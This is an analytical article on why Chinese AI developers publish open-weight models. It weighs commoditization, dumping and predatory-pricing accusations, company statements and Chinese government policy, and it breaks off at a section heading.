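# Why Chinese AI companies release open-weight models, and whether they do it to undercut US labs

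## What is the accusation, and who makes it?

An open-weight model is an AI model with trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and customers use it through an app or an API, a paid interface that lets their software send requests. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading US labs, sell their best models only in closed form. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, drew wide attention to them with its R1 model in January 2025. Its main rivals are Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models, and two younger firms: Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which makes GLM.

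Some US officials, investors and commentators think that Chinese AI companies, or the Chinese government behind them, give models away so that AI becomes too cheap for OpenAI and Anthropic to earn back what they spend. The accusation has several versions, which need different evidence.

Many people call the models "open source". James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected to that usage in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, because a developer can publish a model's weights without releasing its training data or development history.

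Developers that publish their weights also have several ways to earn money. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told the magazine that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access to Kimi K3, its flagship model of July 2026, after other companies begin hosting it. A company with a cloud business, such as Alibaba, can rent out the computers that run the model. A license can also reserve some uses for paying customers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Moonshot requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. Without such a clause, the developer gets no share of what other hosts charge. *Flooding the AI Frontier* (2025), by a startup founder who writes as bturtel, points out that a Chinese developer gets neither data nor revenue when an American company serves its model from an American data center.

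### Commoditize your complement

The theory commentators most often use to explain why a company would do this deliberately comes from *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on the site Joel on Software. In it, the programmer Joel Spolsky set out to explain why large public companies were paying people to write free programs. Complements are products that people usually buy together, such as cars and gas, and when one gets cheaper, people want more of the other. A company therefore gains if its product's complements become commodities, which many competing sellers offer in indistinguishable form at the lowest price they can sustain. Spolsky's clearest case is Microsoft, which took care not to give IBM an exclusive license to its operating system. It could then license the same system to every maker of IBM-compatible machines. PC prices fell and demand for PCs rose, which increased demand for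 operating systems because every PC needed one.

Suppose three buyers would pay $100, $70 and $40 for a finished AI service, and the service needs a $60 model and $30 of cloud computing. At a total price of $90, only the first buyer buys. The model seller takes in $60 and the cloud seller $30. If somebody then releases an equally good model for free, the price of the service falls to $30 and all three buy. Cloud revenue rises to $90, and the model seller's revenue falls to nothing. The buyers gain most, because together they get $210 worth of service for $90, the same amount one of them previously paid for $100 worth.

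A cloud seller without competitors can earn even more by raising its price to $70, which keeps two of the three buyers and brings in $140. A seller with many competitors can't do this, so the gain stays with the buyers. This is why the essayist Gwern, in *Laws of Tech*, described the strategy as one for companies that dominate their own layer of a product while encouraging competition in the next. Among the Chinese companies, Alibaba fits the example reasonably well because it rents out cloud computing. Moonshot and DeepSeek mainly sell access to their own models, so they are closer to the seller whose revenue vanished.

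American firms reason in the same way. Arguing for open models in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's, because Meta's business was not selling access to models. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publishes the Nemotron open-weight models. Forlini (2026) explained in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that open models suit Nvidia because more capable models in wider use mean more customers for the chips that run them.

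In October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board in an email that he wanted to release a small, free model that could run on consumer hardware, partly because this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email, quoted in Willison (2026), came to light in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*. Showing such intent at a Chinese company would take a similar document.

Behavior that fits the strategy is much weaker evidence, as Spolsky knew. He explained Netscape's decision to publish its browser's code as a move to commoditize browsers. But he conceded it was more likely that managers who did not understand the technology had gone along with whatever their developers came up with, and that the plan served the strategy only by coincidence.

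### Dumping and predatory pricing

Showing that a company is commoditizing its complement requires knowing what else it sells and why it released the model. The company need not lose money on the release, and the strategy itself is not illegal. People often call the same conduct "dumping," but dumping is an accusation about prices.

In trade law, dumping means exporting a product at less than its normal value, which is usually its home-market price, or else its cost plus a reasonable profit. The exporter's motive is irrelevant. Under the US Tariff Act, officials must find that imports sell below that value and that they materially injure an American industry, and the remedy is an extra duty on the imports. Congress wrote the law for "merchandise", but model weights don't pass through customs, and a free download has no price on which to charge a duty. Even if the test is applied loosely,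 a model that is free in both China and the US is sold abroad at its home-market price. An accuser would have to argue from cost instead, and then say whether a developer must recover the cost of training from the download or may recover it from its API.

Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Brooke Group* decision, a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing under US antitrust law has had to show that the seller priced below an appropriate measure of its own cost and had a realistic prospect of recovering the losses later through higher prices. Recovering them is hard with open weights, because anyone with a copy can keep running it after the developer raises its prices. The developer could charge more only for later models, and only if customers had no alternatives by then.

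### The commentators

The complement reading circulated on blogs before Congress took an interest. In August 2025 kywch (2025), in *The US–China AI Bet*, quoted with approval the argument that China is "happy commoditizing AI" because it controls energy and "action" (machines that work in the physical world), which gain value as intelligence becomes abundant. George Hotz, the programmer known as geohot (2026), welcomed the same strategy in *The Last Gasps of the Rent Seeking Class*. He wrote that cheap models are an advantage for anyone who makes chips and generates electricity. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, put the case most categorically in Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* in July 2026, writing, "The strategy for China is obvious: commoditize your complements." He pointed to a speech that month in which President Xi Jinping tied openness to AI's move into the physical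 world, where Chinese manufacturers are strong. He added that China would also be glad to weaken the US labs.

In each of these versions, a company gives away its product and the profit goes to its country. Moonshot does not make robots or generate electricity, so the theory explains its choices only if someone directs or rewards the company on the country's behalf. Thompson's evidence for that is mostly the speech. He also thought the alarm in Silicon Valley was "pretty over-blown" as a matter of economics, so he is a poor source for the claim that the strategy is working.

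The accusation of dumping rests on an analogy with manufacturing. Bturtel argued that Chinese subsidies let manufacturers sell abroad at a loss until they held 80% of the solar supply chain, and that free models could have a similar but smaller effect on American AI labs, taking away their pricing power and making it harder to justify spending billions on research. His argument concerns this effect, "whether intentional or not", and he did not claim to know the motive. He wrote that Chinese policy might aim only to speed up adoption at home, might be a defensive response to US chip controls, or might not be a plan at all.

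### What OpenAI and Anthropic said

When DeepSeek's R1 caused a market panic in January 2025, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI did not talk about undercutting. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the model made US export controls on chips even more important. In a Reddit answer recorded by Willison, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights and needed a different strategy, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not the highest priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that open models were overtaking closed ones, not that China was overtaking the United States. He said DeepSeek had benefited from open research and open-source work, such as Meta's Llama models and its programming toolkit PyTorch.

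OpenAI's tone hardened in March 2025, when it described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" in a submission to the White House on its AI Action Plan. It compared the risk of building on DeepSeek's models to that of using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications firm. The description pairs subsidy with a zero price, as a complaint about dumping would, but the harm OpenAI went on to describe was to users' privacy and security, not its own revenue. Five months later, OpenAI published its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, and admitted that Chinese releases had helped prompt them.

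The dispute that made "dumping" a common word for these releases began when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. On July 17 Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official who had just joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures, posted his reactions on X (full text in Onusoz 2026). Ball called K3 a very good model and said distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) could not explain away its performance. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter investment in AI infrastructure. He thought a world that ran mainly on them would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public good, which struck him as a "dystopian hellscape". He also guessed that the administration would eventually decide its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around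 Chinese models, enough to make regulated companies avoid them without a ban.

Ball's account of Chinese motives was mild, although readers took his post as an accusation against China. He did not say that anyone in China had set out to bankrupt OpenAI. He attributed about three quarters of the government's tolerance of open releases to "strategic blindness". He attributed the rest to China's usual aggressive exporting and to a shortage of computing power for serving customers, which made the releases an unintended result of US export controls. He thought the companies released weights partly out of ideology and partly because few people would pay for Chinese models that trail the frontier.

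On July 18 the investor Haseeb Qureshi explained Ball's argument to his critics as the claim that releasing a frontier model's weights "is effectively dumping". According to The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026), Qureshi opposed state intervention but took seriously the possibility that the Chinese state encourages its labs to stay unprofitable. The same newsletter reported a harsher version from a commentator who posts as Growing Daniel, who said that China subsidizes until the competition dies and then raises prices. He called this dumping, but it is an allegation of predatory pricing, which depends on the later price increase.

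Yann LeCun replied to Qureshi, "Soooo, releasing Linux was dumping?" He also listed Apache, PyTorch, Llama and much of the software the internet runs on. These examples show that a zero price isn't enough to prove dumping. They are a weaker argument against the complement theory, because Spolsky wrote his essay to explain why hardware and consulting companies paid for this kind of software, and PyTorch and Llama both came from Meta. They also don't address Qureshi's point about state encouragement.

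Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, agreed with Ball about the economics but didn't share his gloom. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he argued that strong open models thin closed labs' margins, leaving them less profit to reinvest, and that investors who expect this put in less money. He expected both effects to slow the development of the most advanced AI somewhat without toppling OpenAI or Anthropic, and he welcomed the extra time. Lambert, who has visited the Chinese labs, thought they had first opened their models for practical reasons, to get users, attention and feedback.

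Ball and OpenAI both said the post did not state the company's position, and Ball added that he was not urging the government to discourage Chinese AI. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, a spokesperson said Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness" but did show the need for a national framework for testing new models. The senior officials in the same article did not allege dumping either. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, whose office would be a natural place to raise a dumping complaint, called Chinese distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones.

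### The countercharge

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, accused the leading closed labs instead. He wrote on X that they "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", as Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reported. He took Ball's remark about regulatory risk as an admission of how they meant to do it.

On July 24 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used his first post on X to share an open letter defending open weights, which 25 companies had signed by then (Fortune, 2026). The text, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open models widen access to AI, lower costs through competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. The signatories admitted that nobody can recall weights after release, but they opposed a ban because defenders against cyberattacks need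 capable models too. By August 3 more than 270 organizations had signed. The word "China" does not appear in the letter, and the signatories did not discuss whether anyone sells below cost. They argue that cheap open models are good for American buyers, which could be true even if every accusation against the Chinese companies were also true.

Google and OpenAI held back at first, but signed over the following weekend. That left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei explained his position on July 27 in a post on Anthropic's website. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called such models "a public good" so long as they lack dangerous capabilities. He acknowledged that banning American businesses from using them would shield US labs from competition, but wrote that "that has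 never been my goal". He added that a ban would do nothing about the dangers he feared most: an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI, and criminals with a model that nobody can withdraw. He instead asked for tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The post contains no complaint about Chinese prices. Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic could still be right, since testing rules and curbs on distillation could also hamper its competitors, whatever the reason for them. But opponents of a ban have commercial interests too, so those interests don't show which side is right. Forlini observed that everyone who spoke against a ban had a business reason to do so. Nvidia sells the chips, and companies such as the coding platform Replit buy models and want low prices. Zuckerberg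 joined in on August 10 with a 6,500-word essay supporting American open-source AI, which Nolan (2026) reported alongside Meta's release of a new family of open models. He presented Meta's models as an answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, and argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI.

### The House report

Two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, made the most official version of the accusation on November 20, 2026, in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*. Their investigation had begun in April with inquiries to American companies that use Chinese models. One of them, the delivery company DoorDash, later signed the July letter.

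The chairmen's fourth finding, as published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, is that open-weight distribution is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They wrote that state policy and capital support it and that "the monetization phase has begun". They compared the models to Huawei's network equipment and DJI's drones, which American buyers adopted because they were cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove Huawei's equipment. As signs that the terms are already changing, the chairmen cited new licenses that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

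The alleged strategy follows the logic of predatory pricing, with low prices now and higher prices later, but a government could also seek political leverage. It works only if customers cannot easily leave. The chairmen argued that models are harder to get rid of than radios, because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products until nobody can trace them, and replacing one can take months. Bturtel, who is otherwise sympathetic to the charge, doubted that any lock-in exists. Models take instructions in ordinary language, so a developer who uses a routing service can often switch by changing a single parameter. Both can be right, because a chatbot that calls a hosted model can easily be switched to another, while a company that has retrained a model on its own records and tested its products around it has more to redo.

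The recommendations fall under five headings: build an American alternative, find out which models American organizations are running, share information about threats and strengthen defenses, penalize illicit distillation, and set lasting rules with allies. The Record reported in November 2026 that the chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. None of this would protect the prices of closed models, because an American open-weight model good enough to replace Qwen or Kimi would reduce OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins just as the Chinese ones do.

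## Why do the Chinese companies say they release their models?

Executives at the Chinese companies rarely explain their releases as a way to hurt OpenAI or Anthropic. They say the releases bring attention, recruits, help from outside developers and, at the two big cloud firms, cloud sales. Companies have an incentive to describe their motives favorably, so each account has to be checked against what the company sells and what it has kept closed.

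### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has given the fullest explanation, much of it before his company was famous. In July 2024, six months before R1, he gave a Chinese business outlet an interview that ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* later translated. The interviewer asked how DeepSeek could protect its position if it published inventions such as multi-head latent attention, which cuts the memory a model needs to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount. Liang answered that the moats companies build by keeping technology closed are temporary, and that even OpenAI's secrecy couldn't stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's real moat was a team that had learned how to innovate, so the company lost nothing by publishing, and its engineers found it rewarding when others built on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". When the interviewer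 noted that OpenAI and the French company Mistral had abandoned it, Liang promised that DeepSeek would not.

He also had a patriotic reason. He said China had relied on other countries' inventions for thirty years and should start to contribute as its economy developed. He wanted China to earn the respect of the world's engineers, which doesn't require US labs to lose money.

The second source, a leaked transcript, is less reliable. In 2026 DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to Sinocism (2026). Liang spoke to investors for nearly four hours on May 20, and a transcript leaked in July. Feng (2026) reported in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek did not confirm it. The Chinese business site Huxiu published the transcript as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (虎嗅网, 2026). Its editors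 warned that software had transcribed the audio without separating the speakers, and that they had not checked the text against the recording.

The gist of the leaked remarks is probably genuine. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek vouched for the contents to the Daily Economic News (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*). Two months before the leak, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) had reported the same main message, that open-source research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most mental work, would come before commercialization. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Liang was so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round.

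The exact wording of Liang's remarks is uncertain. In Huxiu's text, he seems to describe *not* open-sourcing as a concession to others, which contradicts the surrounding remarks. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026), which translates the text into English, keeps the line but flags it as a likely transcription error. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (elsewhere, 2026), a separate collection of the remarks, instead has him describe open-sourcing as the concession, which fits the context.

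Liang told the investors that openness keeps his staff together. He said DeepSeek's people joined to make something useful to everyone, and that he could not organize them without that shared purpose. When he cut one model's price to a quarter of its previous level, employees cheered in the company chat. He called a stable team the company's core interest, so a policy that helps him keep researchers is valuable to him even if it brings in no revenue.

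Liang admitted that his next argument sounded counterintuitive. Giving away a conventional software product could destroy most of a market worth perhaps a few billion dollars a year, but AI might eventually account for something like 10% of GDP. Liang argued that nobody will let one company keep that much, and that a company that tries will meet resistance until it fails. In his view, a company that limits its own share in advance has better odds of reaching AGI, and even a small share would be enormous. He called this restraint, and open weights are one part of it.

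He also denied that openness costs DeepSeek revenue. Anyone may download the model, but running it cheaply is hard. He said DeepSeek's price was low enough to leave outside hosts no profit. He conceded that the argument depends on modest margins. 李 and 温 quote him as saying that if DeepSeek wanted to charge many times more, other hosts could undercut it with its own model.

ChinaTalk inferred that DeepSeek's main product is API access for businesses. Liang had said that business customers bring in the most revenue, and DeepSeek has released every model since R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, alter or sell the software for free, so companies that run the weights on their own machines pay it nothing. According to a translation in The Low Down, Liang thought that, in the worst case, API sales alone could support a listed company.

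DeepSeek has kept its 2024 promise for two years, even during a surge of users it could have tried to lock in. Liang told the investors that the published weights are the same ones DeepSeek runs itself. Its promise for the future is a little less firm. In Wu's translation, the strongest model "may also be open-sourced", and Reuters, citing the state-owned outlet Yicai, reported that DeepSeek was "likely" to keep its most advanced models open.

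Liang was selling shares in his company that day. *DeepSeeks Plan for AGI is the Costco Hot Dog*, a post on kuber.studio, points out that talk of restraint is also an excellent pitch, and that restraint sacrifices little income for a company whose chip supply and home market already limit what it can earn. The post mostly accepts his account anyway, because DeepSeek had done nearly everything he described before it had outside investors to impress. The 2024 interview strengthens that point, since Liang made several of the same arguments when he said he had no plans to raise money.

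### Alibaba and Baidu

Alibaba's explanation is more conventional. Joe Tsai, its chairman, said in 2025 that free models lead developers to build more applications, and that those applications need computers, which Alibaba rents out. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, told Alibaba's cloud conference that September that large models would become the next operating system, and that he wanted Qwen to be the Android of the AI era. Google gives Android to phone makers and earns its money from searches and app sales on those phones.

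Alibaba does not release all of its models openly, though. It released Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max that September, each its most capable model at the time, only through its own services. It also kept a reasoning version, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, closed in January 2026. This is normal for a cloud business, since the free models attract developers and the best one is available only from Alibaba. But if Alibaba were trying to undercut OpenAI on price, it would be odd to hold back the models that competed most directly with OpenAI's.

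Baidu, the search company, was late and reluctant to release open-weight models. Its founder, Robin Li, was China's best-known critic of open models. He argued in 2024 that a closed model beats an open one of the same size, so getting the same results from an open model requires a bigger one, which costs more to run. That July he called open-source models an "IQ tax", Chinese slang for something that only fools pay for.

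R1 came out the following January. Within a month, Baidu had announced that it would open its next generation of models. Li told investors on an earnings call that Baidu had learned from DeepSeek that people try an open model out of curiosity, which helps it spread. Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 4.5 on June 30, 2025, but launched ERNIE 5.0 as a closed model in November. It seems to have copied a competitor's successful marketing without committing to open releases. Baidu's founder had spent 2024 telling customers to pay for models, so the company probably wasn't following a long-standing plan to make them worthless.

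### The start-ups

Moonshot also changed its mind. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, argued in an interview in early 2024 that closed models would end up ahead because they attract talent and money. But in July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2's weights. Justin Wong, one of its engineers, wrote in a blog post that the first reason was reputation, since people would have paid far less attention to K2 as a closed service. He added that outside developers had quickly adapted the model to other hardware, and that publishing weights forces a team to be honest because strangers have to be able to reproduce its results.

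Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access, so every company that hosts Kimi is a potential competitor, and Moonshot's licenses reflect this. With K2, it sought publicity from its biggest users through a modified MIT license, which required any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. With Kimi K3 in 2026, it added the separate agreement for large hosting businesses. The House chairmen read such clauses as a turn to monetization, and the change does show that Moonshot wants money from hosts. But a start-up that saw others earning money from its model would do the same with or without a national strategy, and DeepSeek has stayed with the MIT license.

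Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to the summary of their prospectuses in *AI prowess redefining business niches* (Cheng, 2026), Zhipu builds foundation models and sells them to companies and governments, while MiniMax focuses more on consumer apps, including voice and video generation. Most of Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2025 came from installing models on customers' own machines. A company like this can use free weights as a sample for a bank or ministry to test before paying for installation and support.

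Liang told his investors that Zhipu's openness felt "forced", unlike DeepSeek's. He is a competitor and gave no evidence, but the remark shows that at least one insider doesn't see the Chinese releases as a joint project. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave a reason more like that of Moonshot's engineer. He said in January 2025 that if he could start again, he would open his models from the first day, because outside criticism and contributions make the technology improve faster.

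Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former Google executive, founded 01.AI in 2023, and the company published well-regarded open models called Yi. By January 2025 Lee had decided that only large companies could afford to train the biggest models, and 01.AI moved much of that work into a joint laboratory with Alibaba. It now sells business software built on other developers' models, including DeepSeek's, because free Chinese models left a small Chinese company little reason to keep training its own.

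Liang told investors that China has far too many companies building foundation models and that three or four will remain in real competition. Chinese developers are the first to face the pressure that American labs complain about, and they have less money to survive it.

### The chip shortage

Another explanation is that the companies lack the computing capacity to serve everyone who wants their models. Kimi K3 is the best example. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled the model, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to release the weights a week later. US export controls have limited Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022, and Kyle Chan of Brookings told the magazine that the labs "talk about it all the time". By publishing the weights, Moonshot lets companies that already own chips serve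 the customers it has to turn away. Chan expected large American platforms such as Databricks to host K3.

In *Has the AI race shifted*, Shao and Graylin (2026) used this to answer the dumping charge. They argued that private companies released open models to adapt to a hardware shortage, not as part of a grand strategy. Foreign cloud providers did much of the work of running the models, so the Chinese developers became known worldwide while others paid for the data centers.

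The shortage explains why a release may cost the developer little. Suppose Moonshot can serve 100,000 customers and 300,000 want Kimi. If other hosts serve the other 200,000, Moonshot loses no sales it could have made. But it does give up some income. A company with more customers than it can serve would normally raise its prices until demand matched its capacity, and Moonshot can't do that once other hosts offer the same model. In return, it gets reputation and whatever the hosts agree to pay under the new license.

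Chan himself did not think chip limits fully explained the practice, and DeepSeek's case supports his view. Liang said at the investor meeting that demand, not computing power, would ultimately limit sales to businesses. He complained at length about chips, but mainly because he could not train bigger models. Outside hosts do not help with that problem, because DeepSeek cannot train its next model on the computers they buy to run its existing ones. The chip shortage was plainly pressing for Moonshot in July 2026, but for DeepSeek it looks like an additional reason to release models openly, which Liang had already chosen to do.

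### Does the complement theory fit?

The complement theory fits Alibaba and Baidu, which both rent out cloud computing, and Alibaba's executives themselves link its open models to its cloud business. The theory fits best inside China, where a company that adopts Qwen may well rent its computers from Alibaba. An American start-up that runs Qwen on Amazon's servers pays Amazon instead. To profit from cheap models in the United States, Alibaba would need a much larger cloud business there.

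This explanation fits the start-ups less well. Moonshot and DeepSeek have little to sell besides their models, and Zhipu's installation and support services are only a partial complement. MiniMax's apps need a model, but MiniMax already has one, and publishing it helps anyone who wants to build a competing app.

Wu suggests in notes to the translation that the theory could still apply to DeepSeek if its real product is running models and the weights are the complement. Free weights would then increase demand for a service that DeepSeek provides more cheaply than anyone else. This explanation holds if Liang is right that outside hosts can't match his costs, but it doesn't fit Moonshot, which had to stop selling the service within days.

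A better argument for the accusation doesn't depend on complements. A challenger might gain just because the leader earns less. If lower profit margins slow the closed labs down, as Lambert expected, everyone behind them has time to catch up.

But a challenger that releases its model bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with the others. For example, one of six equal-sized challengers might publish its weights, lose $30 million in API sales to other hosts, and weaken the leader enough that $120 million of business moves to the six. Each would get $20 million, leaving the company that published $10 million worse off and each of the other five $20 million better off. The company that published would come out ahead only if the release cost it less than $20 million.

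That condition is plausible. A company loses few sales to other hosts if it can't serve its own customers or if those hosts can't beat its price. The chip shortage also explains why such a company would need to publish the weights rather than just cut its API price. It can't serve enough people to move the world price by itself, but hosts with plenty of chips can. So DeepSeek and Moonshot could both have a real incentive to squeeze the leader, though that doesn't show that either acted on it.

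Liang came close to endorsing the idea in front of his investors. "Those who take more will be defeated by those who take less," he said in Wu's translation, and he predicted that OpenAI would not get the monopoly it had hoped for because Chinese companies could provide the same service for less. He also knew that competitors would not welcome his price cuts. An accuser could fairly quote all of this, but Liang was describing how he expected a greedy company to lose, and he said DeepSeek would benefit by having a better chance of building AGI. He also said he was willing to help Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot improve, which fits a belief in sharing better than a plan to corner the market afterward.

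His prediction may be wrong in any case. The writer at kuber.studio, who compared DeepSeek's low margins to Costco's, noted that low margins win only when customers can switch easily. Apple has charged high margins for two decades without losing its buyers to cheaper phones. Liang's own research goal would make switching harder. He wants a model that can join a company, spend two months learning how it works, as a new employee would, and keep what it has learned. A customer would then have a strong reason not to replace that model with a cheaper one.

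## Does the Chinese government direct the releases?

The complement theory explains Moonshot's and DeepSeek's releases only if the Chinese government directs or rewards them. Officials could order companies to publish weights, or pay only those that do. Or they may have noticed that companies were already publishing weights, liked the results and encouraged more releases. The House chairmen's charge of "a deliberate PRC strategy" could describe either.

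### Which came first

Chinese companies were publishing model weights almost two years before DeepSeek's R1. Zhipu released ChatGLM-6B in March 2023, Alibaba released Qwen-7B that August, and DeepSeek released its first coding models in November. *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues for Stanford's DigiChina project, explains that many Chinese labs at first built on Meta's Llama. Even ModelScope, a large Chinese site for sharing models, began in November 2022 as a project of Alibaba and a committee of computer scientists, according to the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organization.

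The government already favored open source in general. Its 2017 AI plan listed open source among its basic principles, and its 2021 five-year plan encouraged companies to publish software code. In 2020 the industry ministry backed a new nonprofit, the OpenAtom Foundation, to host open-source projects. But in articles summarized by the research firm China Policy, Chinese advisers also worried about relying on American software. In 2019 a science reporter warned that Google and Meta controlled the dominant tools for building AI, and in 2021 a government technologist warned about dependence on American platforms such as GitHub.

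Beijing began to treat open models as a Chinese strength after R1 came out in January 2025. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes China's leaders as "seemingly surprised by their developers' success". The leaders then invited AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and encouraged local governments to adopt AI faster.

This sequence makes it unlikely that a central plan started the releases. It doesn't rule out that officials privately encouraged companies before 2025, and it doesn't show why companies have kept publishing since. The House chairmen could be right about why Beijing supports the releases now, even if they are wrong about how the releases began.

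### What officials have asked for

The most important policy document is the "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. Its organizing principle is widespread adoption, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The State Council set targets for using AI in science, industry, public services, governance and international cooperation. On open source, it promised to support communities that share models, tools and datasets. It also encouraged universities to count open-source contributions toward students' credits and teachers' records, and called for open-source projects and development tools with "international influence".

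The House chairmen wrote that the State Council had "explicitly directed" the building of an open-source ecosystem with influence abroad. That is fair, since the council plainly wants foreigners to use Chinese open-source technology. But the council's passage offers measures such as course credit. It doesn't require any company to publish weights, and it contains nothing about selling below cost or weakening foreign competitors.

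Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, has published several articles on open source, which China Policy also summarized. In one from February 2025, Gao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Engineering attributed much of DeepSeek's popularity to open source, which lets developers adapt a model without paying the full cost of training one. In another, from May 2026, the journal's economics editors and a research institute praised open source as a way to "concentrate collective force" by spreading costs among participants.

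Gou Husheng, who chairs a state-owned engineering consultancy, came closer to the American accusation in September 2025, when he credited China's open models with breaking the monopoly of US technology firms' closed systems. He clearly approved, but he was describing something he thought had already happened. He also acknowledged that Chinese AI had relied on foreign programming frameworks.

State media present the releases as a benefit to the world and, more recently, as good business. In February 2025, China Daily (2025) contrasted DeepSeek's "open collaboration" with the "Western closed-source monopoly model". On November 21, 2026, the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, reported that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide, a figure from the industry ministry. Its reporters wrote that such models give developing countries cheap access to advanced AI, and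 that companies don't have to give up commercial returns to release them. Such coverage shows what officials want credit for, but it is weak evidence of who decided to release the models.

### The "ecosystem binding" passage

The House report's best documentary evidence of strategic intent is a quotation in the foreword, which the House Committee on Homeland Security published. According to the chairmen, researchers at "a state academy" had written that China uses both "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding" so that users come to rely on Chinese technology for the long term. If a ministry had written that in a plan, it would be strong evidence for the accusation. But the foreword doesn't name the researchers, and academy researchers advise the government but don't decide what companies release.

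In June 2025 the robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan, in *China's AI Gambit*, made a similar argument, which ChinaTalk published in translation. His model was the spread of TCP/IP, the American protocols that run the internet. The US Defense Department paid universities and contractors to write versions for the main kinds of computer, some of which became freely available, and it required every machine on its network to switch over on January 1, 1983. Liu wanted Chinese AI to spread in four steps:

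1. Impress the most adventurous users with models as good as America's.
2. Win over developers by publishing code and models.
3. Reach mainstream users by turning Chinese interfaces and model formats into international standards.
4. Reach everyone else by sending Chinese experts to work abroad.

He also wanted companies to export products with Chinese standards built in, so that anyone who adopted the product would adopt the standard too.

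This resembles "ecosystem binding", but neither of the chairmen's quoted phrases appears in the translation. Liu directs a center at a Shenzhen robotics institute and runs a robotics company. He doesn't make policy, and "a state academy" would be an odd description of his employer.

The description would better suit the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where researchers were writing about open source at the time. *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published in the academy's journal early that year, offered advice prompted by DeepSeek's success. *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence* (Zheng and Li, 2025), in the same issue, weighed the strengths and weaknesses of both approaches and treated the choice between them as unsettled. Neither article is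 confirmed as the source of the quotation.

Liu's article is some evidence that Beijing had no settled strategy in mid-2025. He complained that China trailed the United States in open-source communities and technical standards. He urged it to move from a passive posture to a proactive one and to "formulate and implement" a plan for taking its AI abroad. He would have had less reason to urge this if he had thought Beijing was already doing it.

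Two months later the State Council called for open-source projects with international influence, so officials were at least thinking along similar lines. But Liu wanted Chinese technology to become the world's default, as American technology had before it. That would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic if it worked, though he did not propose making AI too cheap for them to survive.

### Money, electricity and shares

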